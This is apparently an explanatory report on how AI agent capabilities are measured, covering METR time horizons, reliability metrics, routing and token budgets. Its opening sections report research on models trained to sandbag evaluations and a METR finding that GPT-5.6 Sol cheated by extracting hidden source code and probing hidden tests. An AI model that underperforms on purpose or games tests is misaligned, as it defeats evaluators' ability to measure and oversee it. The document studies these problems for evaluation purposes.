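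Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a trial of this kind with staff from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform. A second team had to identify which ones, first in 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models, and then in another 80 hours in which it could train them. In the first phase, it classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that had not been trained to underperform. In the second phase, it classified two of the five correctly.

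Detection failed, but training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every model built to underperform. It sometimes also improved models that had not been built to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting deception but a much smaller one for measuring capability. Training on examples from other tasks did not work, which is the difficulty Redwood Research describes in the case of collusion.

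In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) obtained a similar result with eleven models from three families. Their new method closed 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as further training did.

These results are encouraging, but in both cases researchers had built the underperformance into the models. Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. Both sandbagging models in their final trial also came from the same base model, and the tests had clear right answers.

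This matters more if models sandbag without anyone training them to. Redwood Research judged, when it wrote, that existing models were not capable enough to sandbag selectively, in which case testing an obedient version would be enough. That assumption now looks less safe, since IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy institute's overview, describes growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. An evaluator who wants an upper bound therefore has good reason to train the model on the task even if its behaviour does not look suspicious.

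### When cheating inflates a score

A test score can also exceed a model's actual ability. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR reports that the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer in one task, and used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests in another.

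The model's time horizon at a 50% success rate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol would be roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at 11.3 hours, but far ahead of both at 270 hours. Discarding the doubtful runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

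METR's standard method suits an evaluator who wants a lower bound, because it credits a model only for work the model demonstrably did. It can set an upper bound too low, because it gives a score of zero to a model that took a shortcut, even though the model might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

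### Choosing the best answer afterwards

Even when every run is honest, a score can also mislead if someone counts only the best of many answers. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary benchmarks miss most of what existing models could achieve together. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks covering coding, reasoning, medicine and other subjects, and calculated how well an ideal chooser would do.

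| Way of choosing | Average accuracy | Average cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
| Best model for each question, known in advance | 88.8% | 54% |
| Any correct answer from one run of every model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Any correct answer from ten runs of every model | 95.2% | 82% |

The percentages in the last column look larger than the gains in accuracy because they are averages of the error reductions on 16 benchmarks, some of which the best model had nearly mastered. On one set of Python problems, errors fell from 2.6% to 0.5%, which counts as a cut of 80%. The average error rate instead falls from 17.6% to 11.2% with the ideal model for each question, a cut of 36%, and to 4.8% with ten runs of every model, a cut of 73%.

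The 54% figure is for a chooser who knows in advance how likely each model is to answer each question correctly. The 82% figure is for a chooser who collects 210 answers per question and has a perfect judge, free of charge, to pick out a correct one. The abstract says the comparison is at matched cost, but by the paper's figures the 210 answers cost an average of $9.34 per question, about 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model.

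Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, explains why these are different kinds of choice. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the models' chances of answering a question correctly, then a user who commits to one model before seeing any answer has at best the highest of them. Someone who may credit any correct answer afterwards has, if the models' errors are independent, a chance of:

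1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If ten models each have a 10% chance of success, a user who must commit to one beforehand succeeds 10% of the time, while a user who can choose after seeing all the results succeeds 65% of the time. This is the pass@k calculation again, with different models in place of repeated attempts. It can give guessing a high score, since ten blind guesses at a question with four possible answers will include the right one 94% of the time.

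The advantage of choosing afterwards may be smaller in practice. Chen used 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 models and found that, compared with an ideal choice in advance, choosing afterwards added 0.4 percentage points on school mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science. Fowler and colleagues' averages for a single run of each model show a similar gain of 2.9 points.

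Programs called routers try to choose the right model for a user in advance, by sending each question to the one that seems most likely to answer it correctly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below the ideal choice. A simple method that looks up similar past questions was among the top two on every benchmark. When Lu and colleagues gave eight routers more than ten times as much training data, larger language encoders and more thorough training, accuracy rose by an average of only 1.24 points.

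Their explanation is that routers learn which models are good in general, but not which will succeed on a particular question. The ideal chooser gains most on hard questions that only a few models get right, and those few may include models that are weaker overall.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026), a comparison covering 33 models and 21 datasets, likewise found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the averages from *LLMRouterBench* as 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for a chooser that already knows which answers are correct. The best router captured about a sixth of the possible gain. Part of the remainder is luck that no router could predict, but Lu and colleagues found that most of the gap on their own benchmark remained when they judged each model on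 its majority answer across ten attempts instead of on a single answer.

A user today cannot get the 54% cut in errors, because no known router chooses nearly well enough. Fowler and colleagues call these gains "achievable today" in their introduction, but acknowledge in their conclusion that the frontier they calculate is "not a deployment strategy".

The 82% cut is easier to achieve on tasks where a user can check answers easily and can afford to collect them. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run many models and keep whichever program passes. On medical calculations, Fowler and colleagues' method raises accuracy from 70.5% to 96.6%, but a doctor would have to recognise the right result among 210 candidates, and a doctor who could do that reliably would have little need for the models.

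## How often the system must succeed

The definition of a gun's effective ceiling sets no minimum success rate, but a time horizon always has one. The horizon is measured by how long a human expert would need for a task, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate has a much shorter horizon at 80% and a far shorter one at 99%.

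### How METR computes a time horizon

METR needs to know how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If three experts take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

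The agent makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. If *t* is the human time for a task, their formula is:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50% whatever the value of *β*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the 80% horizon, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter, which gives:

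t₈₀ = h × 4^(−1/β)

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's original time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a *β* of about 0.81. Someone who needs GPT-5 to succeed 80% of the time can therefore give it only tasks less than a fifth as long as those it completes half the time.

METR has since measured much stronger models, but with less precision. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. A comment from April 2026 in a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* puts the 80% horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour. If that applies to Opus 4.6, its two horizons differ by a factor of about ten, compared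 with five and a half for GPT-5. But the gap may not have grown, because the factor is only about five at the low end of the confidence interval.

The uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set behind these figures. Only five of the set's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in *Time Horizon 1.1* and estimated the rest.

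In November 2026, METR published new measurements in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using an updated task set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

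Errors in the human times affect every model's horizon at once. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

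### The half-life model

How fast should the horizon shrink as the required success rate rises? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its success rate then halves with every added horizon length, as the amount of a radioactive substance halves with every half-life:

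P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's suggested explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing at any one of them ruins the whole. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

t = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it, or about one seventieth. Each further nine (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by ten. The table compares the half-life model's horizons for GPT-5 with those from a curve of the type METR uses, fitted to the two published figures. All rows below the 80% row are extrapolated.

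| Success rate required | Half-life model | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min |
| 95% | 10 min | 4 min |
| 99% | 2 min | 30 seconds |

The half-life model overestimates the horizon at an 80% success rate. It predicts a horizon about three times shorter than at 50%, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The two curves diverge further at higher success rates and differ by a factor of four at 99%.

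Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, as they did in early 2025, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports, the lag is 22 months, or about 29 months using METR's type of curve. These estimates assume that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects the two trends to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are, but nobody has measured the trend at 99%.

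### Tasks an agent always or never solves

The half-life model is much worse at predicting results on individual tasks. If tasks of equal length are equally hard, the model gives GPT-5 about a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. Six runs at a task would then all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. In METR's test, GPT-5's runs all succeeded or all failed on about two-thirds of the tasks in that range.

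The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures. The analysis predicted about 60% if the runs were independent.

A version of the half-life model can still be compatible with this. In a footnote, Ord allowed that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, each with its own constant failure rate. The average success rate over such tasks falls more slowly at long lengths, because the remaining successes come mostly from the easier kinds of task. The agent then appears to become less likely to fail as it goes on, even if that isn't true of any single task.

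By 2026 Ord had concluded that agents' failure rates really decline during a task. Zhao objects that the horizon curve cannot show this. Any curve of METR's type with a *β* of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates, and it is equally compatible with failure rates that rise or fall during each task. A model falls in this category if its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon, and GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon.

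The half-life model also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous answer. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A follow-up experiment indicated that most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A model from another family, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, showed a larger drop. How far this carries over to stronger models and realistic software tasks is uncertain, but the results are a reason not to treat a long task as a series of short ones.

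For planning, the half-life model gives a rough estimate of an agent's average success across many tasks, but it is little help in predicting whether the agent will complete a particular one.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. Short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to measure reliably how long people take to do them. The result would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks.

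To be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is at least 99%, an evaluator needs 299 successes in a row. These must come from many different tasks, because an agent that always solves a handful of tasks may never solve others of the same length. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent scores 99%, so the evaluator would be measuring the quality of the test as much as the agent.

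Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Every estimate for GPT-5 at 90% and 95% in the table above falls in that range, where a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

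Kwa and colleagues found that they could not confidently measure time horizons at success rates such as 95%. A buyer who needs 99% reliability has to test the agent on their own work.

### At least one success, or no failures

The required success rate also depends on whether a user needs only one of several attempts to succeed or all of them. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all *k* succeed (pass^k) is p^k.

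An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a 0.0006% chance of succeeding in all ten. To have a 95% chance of succeeding in all ten, it would need to succeed 99.5% of the time.

The 97% figure describes usable capability when failures do little harm and success is easy to recognise, as for a programmer with a thorough set of tests. When every failure does harm, the relevant figure is 0.0006%. An agent paying ten invoices, for example, sends money to the wrong account with each mistake.

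Cheap failures are not enough if the user cannot recognise success reliably. Suppose a check passes every correct answer but also passes 10% of wrong ones, and the agent is right 30% of the time. The user keeps trying until an answer passes. That answer is correct with probability:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 81%

This figure depends only on the agent and the check, so further attempts cannot raise it. If the agent is right 5% of the time, the figure falls to about 34%.

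Both formulas also require a success rate for the specific task, and an average over different tasks can be badly misleading. The next table compares two agents that each average 50%. One has a 50% chance of solving each task. The other, which resembles GPT-5 near its horizon, always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest.

| Result of six attempts at each task | Even chance on every task | Always, never and even chance, a third each |
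|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 98% | 66% |
| Six successes | 2% | 34% |

Repeated attempts therefore help the second agent much less than the formula for the average suggests, and requiring it to succeed every time lowers its success rate much less. Evidence from METR's runs supports this. Zhao cites an analysis of the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. On average, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas the half-life model predicts that it would be four times shorter if tasks of the same length were equally hard.

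A single success can still be a useful warning. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after two errors, one of which a person had to correct. One trial is little evidence of how often a software firm could rely on the agent. But it was enough for them to warn Apple about automated spam, since a spammer can succeed even if Apple rejects many submissions.

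### The cost of a success

Where a user can keep trying, the success rate translates into money. Let *c* be the cost of an attempt, including the cost of checking the result, and *C* the expected cost of getting one success. The user always pays for one attempt. With probability 1 − *p* it fails, and the user is back at the start:

C = c + (1 − p)C, so C = c/p

If each attempt costs $5 and 30% succeed, each success costs $16.67 on average. If a person paid $60 an hour also spends ten minutes checking each result, each attempt costs $15 and each success costs $50 on average, two-thirds of it for checking.

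If each failure also does damage that costs *f* to put right, the formula becomes:

C = (c + (1 − p)f) / p

If each failure does $200 of damage (*f*) and each attempt costs $5, a success costs $483 at a 30% success rate and $28 at 90%. Tripling the success rate cuts the cost by a factor of 17, compared with a factor of three when failures do no damage. A cheap but unreliable agent may therefore be the best choice for a job where failures are harmless, but very expensive for one where they do damage.

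The value to use for *f* is the average damage per failure, which rare disasters can dominate. If 99 failures cost $1 each and the hundredth costs $100,000, the average is about $1,000. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, describes a common pattern among agents in which most failures are benign but some are catastrophic. A short trial may contain no catastrophic failures, which would make the estimate of *f* far too low.

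Averages over mixed tasks are misleading here too. Users need to limit the number of attempts per task, or they will keep paying for attempts at tasks the agent can never solve. With a limit of six, an agent with an even chance on every task costs 2*c* per solved task. An agent that always solves a third of its tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest costs about 4.5*c*, although both agents average 50% per attempt. Stopping after two attempts reduces the second agent's cost to about 2.6*c*, but leaves unsolved some tasks that another attempt would have solved.

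### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Average accuracy leaves out much of what these calculations need. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability under four headings, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

- **Consistency** is whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
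- **Robustness** is how much accuracy survives when a tool fails, a database returns its fields in a different order or a user rephrases a request.
- **Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- **Safety** is how often the agent breaks rules such as a ban on destructive operations, and how serious the consequences are.

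Their measure of consistency of outcome is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each one. An agent scores 1 if, for each task, it either always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it has an even chance on every task. The agent modelled on GPT-5 in the last table would score 0.67. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

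Users can have much less to check when they can predict which tasks an agent will get right. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right. If its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, a user can accept the 70 and redo the other 30, but if its confidence carries no information, the user has to check all 100.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly and was similar across all the leading developers' models. The researchers say consistency and predictability most need improvement.

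Their overall score is an equal average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and a different weighting could give a different result for a particular use. The score also depends partly on accuracy, because it measures predictability by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores about 0.95. One that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.75, although its confidence is equally well calibrated. Rising accuracy should therefore have raised the overall score somewhat, which makes the small improvement more striking.

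They treat safety as a separate condition that an agent has to meet and leave it out of the overall score, because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. For agents that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds recoverability to the list. If a user can easily undo an agent's mistakes, each failure does less harm, even when the agent fails just as often.

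## How much time, money and computation the system is allowed

The definition of a gun's effective ceiling required 20 seconds of fire at one aircraft. An evaluator makes a similar choice when deciding how much time, money and computation an agent may use on one task. Either choice affects the reported figure even if the gun or agent stays the same. Requiring a longer engagement lowered a gun's effective ceiling, whereas a larger budget usually raises an agent's score.

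The limit on an agent can be in tokens, money, hours or turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and reads the result.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens for a task can use them in one run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million each. Researchers call the first approach serial and the second parallel. A long run gives the agent room to explore and correct its mistakes. Separate runs let it start again, which helps if it tends to go wrong early.

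AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. One long run uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 short runs have a 72% chance of at least one success, so they are a much better use of the tokens. But if, within 2 million tokens, the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 25 short runs still solve only 5% of the tasks, and the long run solves six times as many. GPT-5 was closer to the second case, because it solved most of the tasks near its horizon either every time or never.

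Adding guns to a site had the same limitation. Four guns fired four times as many shells in 20 seconds as one gun did, but the shells could not reach any higher.

### Drawing a capability curve

A capability curve plots performance against the budget. Evaluators do not need a separate test for each point on it. They can let every run continue to a high limit and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. If *κᵢ* is that number for run *i*, and there are *N* runs, the height of the curve at budget *t* is:

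S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

Suppose an agent makes five runs, each with a limit of 20 million tokens. Three runs succeed, after 1 million, 4 million and 18 million tokens, and the other two fail. The success rate rises to 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 4 million and 60% at 18 million. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens would have reported 20%.

The budget axis is usually logarithmic, so each doubling takes up the same width. In AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. In the example where the model goes from 5% to 30%, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

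A point on the curve may differ from the result of a test at that budget, because an agent with plenty of tokens left may hold back an answer it would have submitted under a tighter limit. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points to curves from METR that jump at the very end because some models waited until the last available moment to answer, so the earlier parts of those curves understate what the models could have done with smaller budgets.

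### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

In mid-2026 AISI published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues), a study of how much difference the budget makes. The study tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added existing results from two sets of hacking tests. All the models used the same simple scaffold. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and continued.

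Each model ran ten times on every task in the five main benchmarks and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In five of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other five they told it only that the answer had been saved. A run also ended if the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

The next table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the limit in the study.

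| Benchmark | Subject | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
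| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's summary reports that scores on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The small gains on these benchmarks are compatible with that rise, because the published tests with the largest token limits already allow 7 million or more. Other published tests of the same benchmarks allow fewer than 1 million and miss most of the gain.

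The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks, because the study used only twelve of the benchmark's problems and the gain amounts to about one and a half of them.

On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. A model giving medical advice has no comparable way to check its answers.

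In the hacking tests, by contrast, all ten models were still improving when they reached AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per task, so even their scores at that limit are lower bounds. About 8% of the 71 narrow tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens.

How a run ends helps show whether its budget was too small. When McFadyen and colleagues gave no feedback, about a third of the TerminalBench runs used up all their tokens, and some of these might have succeeded with a larger budget. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself, so more tokens would have made little difference without a change of method.

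In these curves, a run counts as a success if any of its answers is correct, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. The published curves are therefore most relevant to users who can recognise a correct answer. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where answers after the first added 25 points when the model was told which answers were wrong and 9 points when it was not.

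McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Ten short runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains again depend on someone being able to pick out the right answer. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was under three percentage points and appeared only when the total budget was close to the limit. The three newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

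Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that the researchers analysed task by task, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on four. The newest model in the main experiment dates from March 2026. If the pattern has continued, the models now on sale gain more from a large budget than the tested models did.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared the time a human expert needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. The relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.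 This rule rises faster than the fitted line and is only a loose guide.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget is more likely to run out before an agent finishes them. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million for each hour of expert work. If every task needed tokens at that rate, an agent with 2.5 million could not finish a task that would take an expert more than an hour and 40 minutes, however capable the agent was. A budget of 50 million would be enough for a task of about 33 hours.

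AISI's estimates of the time horizon show a similar effect. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, lengthened the most capable models' 80% horizon on narrow hacking tasks about sevenfold, from about two hours to about 14. For one recent model, the same increase lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours.

The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's report on the study gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 80 days grows about 24-fold, while one that doubles every 50 days grows about 160-fold.

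Older models gained less from the larger budget, so raising the limit makes the trend steeper. A forecaster who uses only the low-budget results may therefore predict that a given capability will arrive later than it does. Applying the steeper trend to every kind of work risks the opposite error. These horizons come from hacking tasks, in which an agent can usually tell whether an attempt has worked. AISI notes that METR's results suggest less benefit from very large budgets on some software tasks.

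### Limits on elapsed time

Some evaluators limit hours as well as tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products, allows each run 10 hours and 5 million tokens. The agent has a graphics processor for its experiments and can check its remaining time and tokens at any point.

The 5 million tokens in *Agent in a Bottle* are not comparable with 5 million in AISI's study because the two count tokens differently. *Agent in a Bottle* weights tokens by roughly what they cost, so text the model writes counts twice as much as new text it reads, and text it has already read and stored counts very little. AISI counts all tokens equally. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so the same run could use up a budget much sooner under AISI's method.

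A time limit also limits how many tokens a system can use. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that a 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench allows about 7.3 million tokens, or 2.2 million an hour. At that rate, a single run of 50 million tokens would take almost 23 hours, while ten parallel runs of 5 million tokens each would finish in a little over two hours. Someone with a deadline can therefore pay for more parallel attempts but may not have time for a longer one.

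The number of tokens an agent uses in an hour also depends on how fast and how busy the provider's computers are. Two evaluators who give the same model three hours may get different scores for that reason alone. McFadyen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by limiting tokens and repeating any run in which a single response took more than 90 minutes.

### What different users can afford

AISI's low limit of 2.5 million tokens is too low to represent an ordinary user's budget. In its March 2026 experiments, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At those prices, 2.5 million tokens cost roughly 50 cents to $3. An amateur who wanted to break into a network would be unlikely to give up after spending so little. For a misuse threshold, the result at 50 million tokens is a better guide to what even a user with a modest budget could do.

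The larger budget may be unrealistic for routine work. A small firm with 1,000 jobs a month would pay $10,000 a month at $10 each, and might prefer a cheaper agent that fails at some of them. Other published results cost even more per task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

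Some users spend on that scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median use of agents by its own researchers at $2,400 a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day. An engineer paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the median OpenAI researcher uses about twice that amount in agents, and the heaviest users about nineteen times.

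A single run with a high limit can also be poor value. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March experiments, recommends calculating the cost per success. This is high with a very small budget because almost no runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. For the model that goes from 5% to 30%, a success costs about $8 with 2 million tokens and $33 with 50 million, if every run uses its full budget at 20 cents per million tokens. But the cheaper runs don't help a user who needs one of the tasks that take more than 2 million tokens.

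### Agents against human labour

Ord calculated how much an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. He took METR's chart of time horizons against spending and divided the spending by the horizon. The chart covered models from 2025 and earlier, and the human engineers in it cost $120 an hour.

| Model | Point on its curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Cheapest | $0.40 |
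| Grok 4 | Start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

As GPT-5's horizon increases from 45 minutes to two hours, its hourly cost rises ninefold. Because the tasks are also longer, the cost per task rises from about $10 to $240. At two hours, the agent costs as much per hour as the engineer and still fails half the time. Ord compares results like these to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do at any price, not what most people can drive.

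The dollar figures are rough, and Ord warns against relying on the comparison with human pay. The figures for OpenAI's models are probably too high, because METR estimated them from the price of o1, an expensive earlier model. Dividing the whole budget by the horizon may also overstate the cost of a typical success, since an agent that finishes early doesn't use the whole budget. The shape of the curves is better evidence than their level. Human costs rise roughly in proportion to the length of the task, while each model eventually reaches a point where more spending brings almost no improvement.

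METR (2026) turned this difference into a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which people and an agent would make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent is better value at smaller budgets, and people are better value at larger ones.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that people needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then gave agents the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let them try to beat it. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000.

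GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR ran the final versions again. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements and then slowed down. METR's explanation is that agents can find only the easier kinds of improvement. A second run costs as much as the first but produces less improvement.

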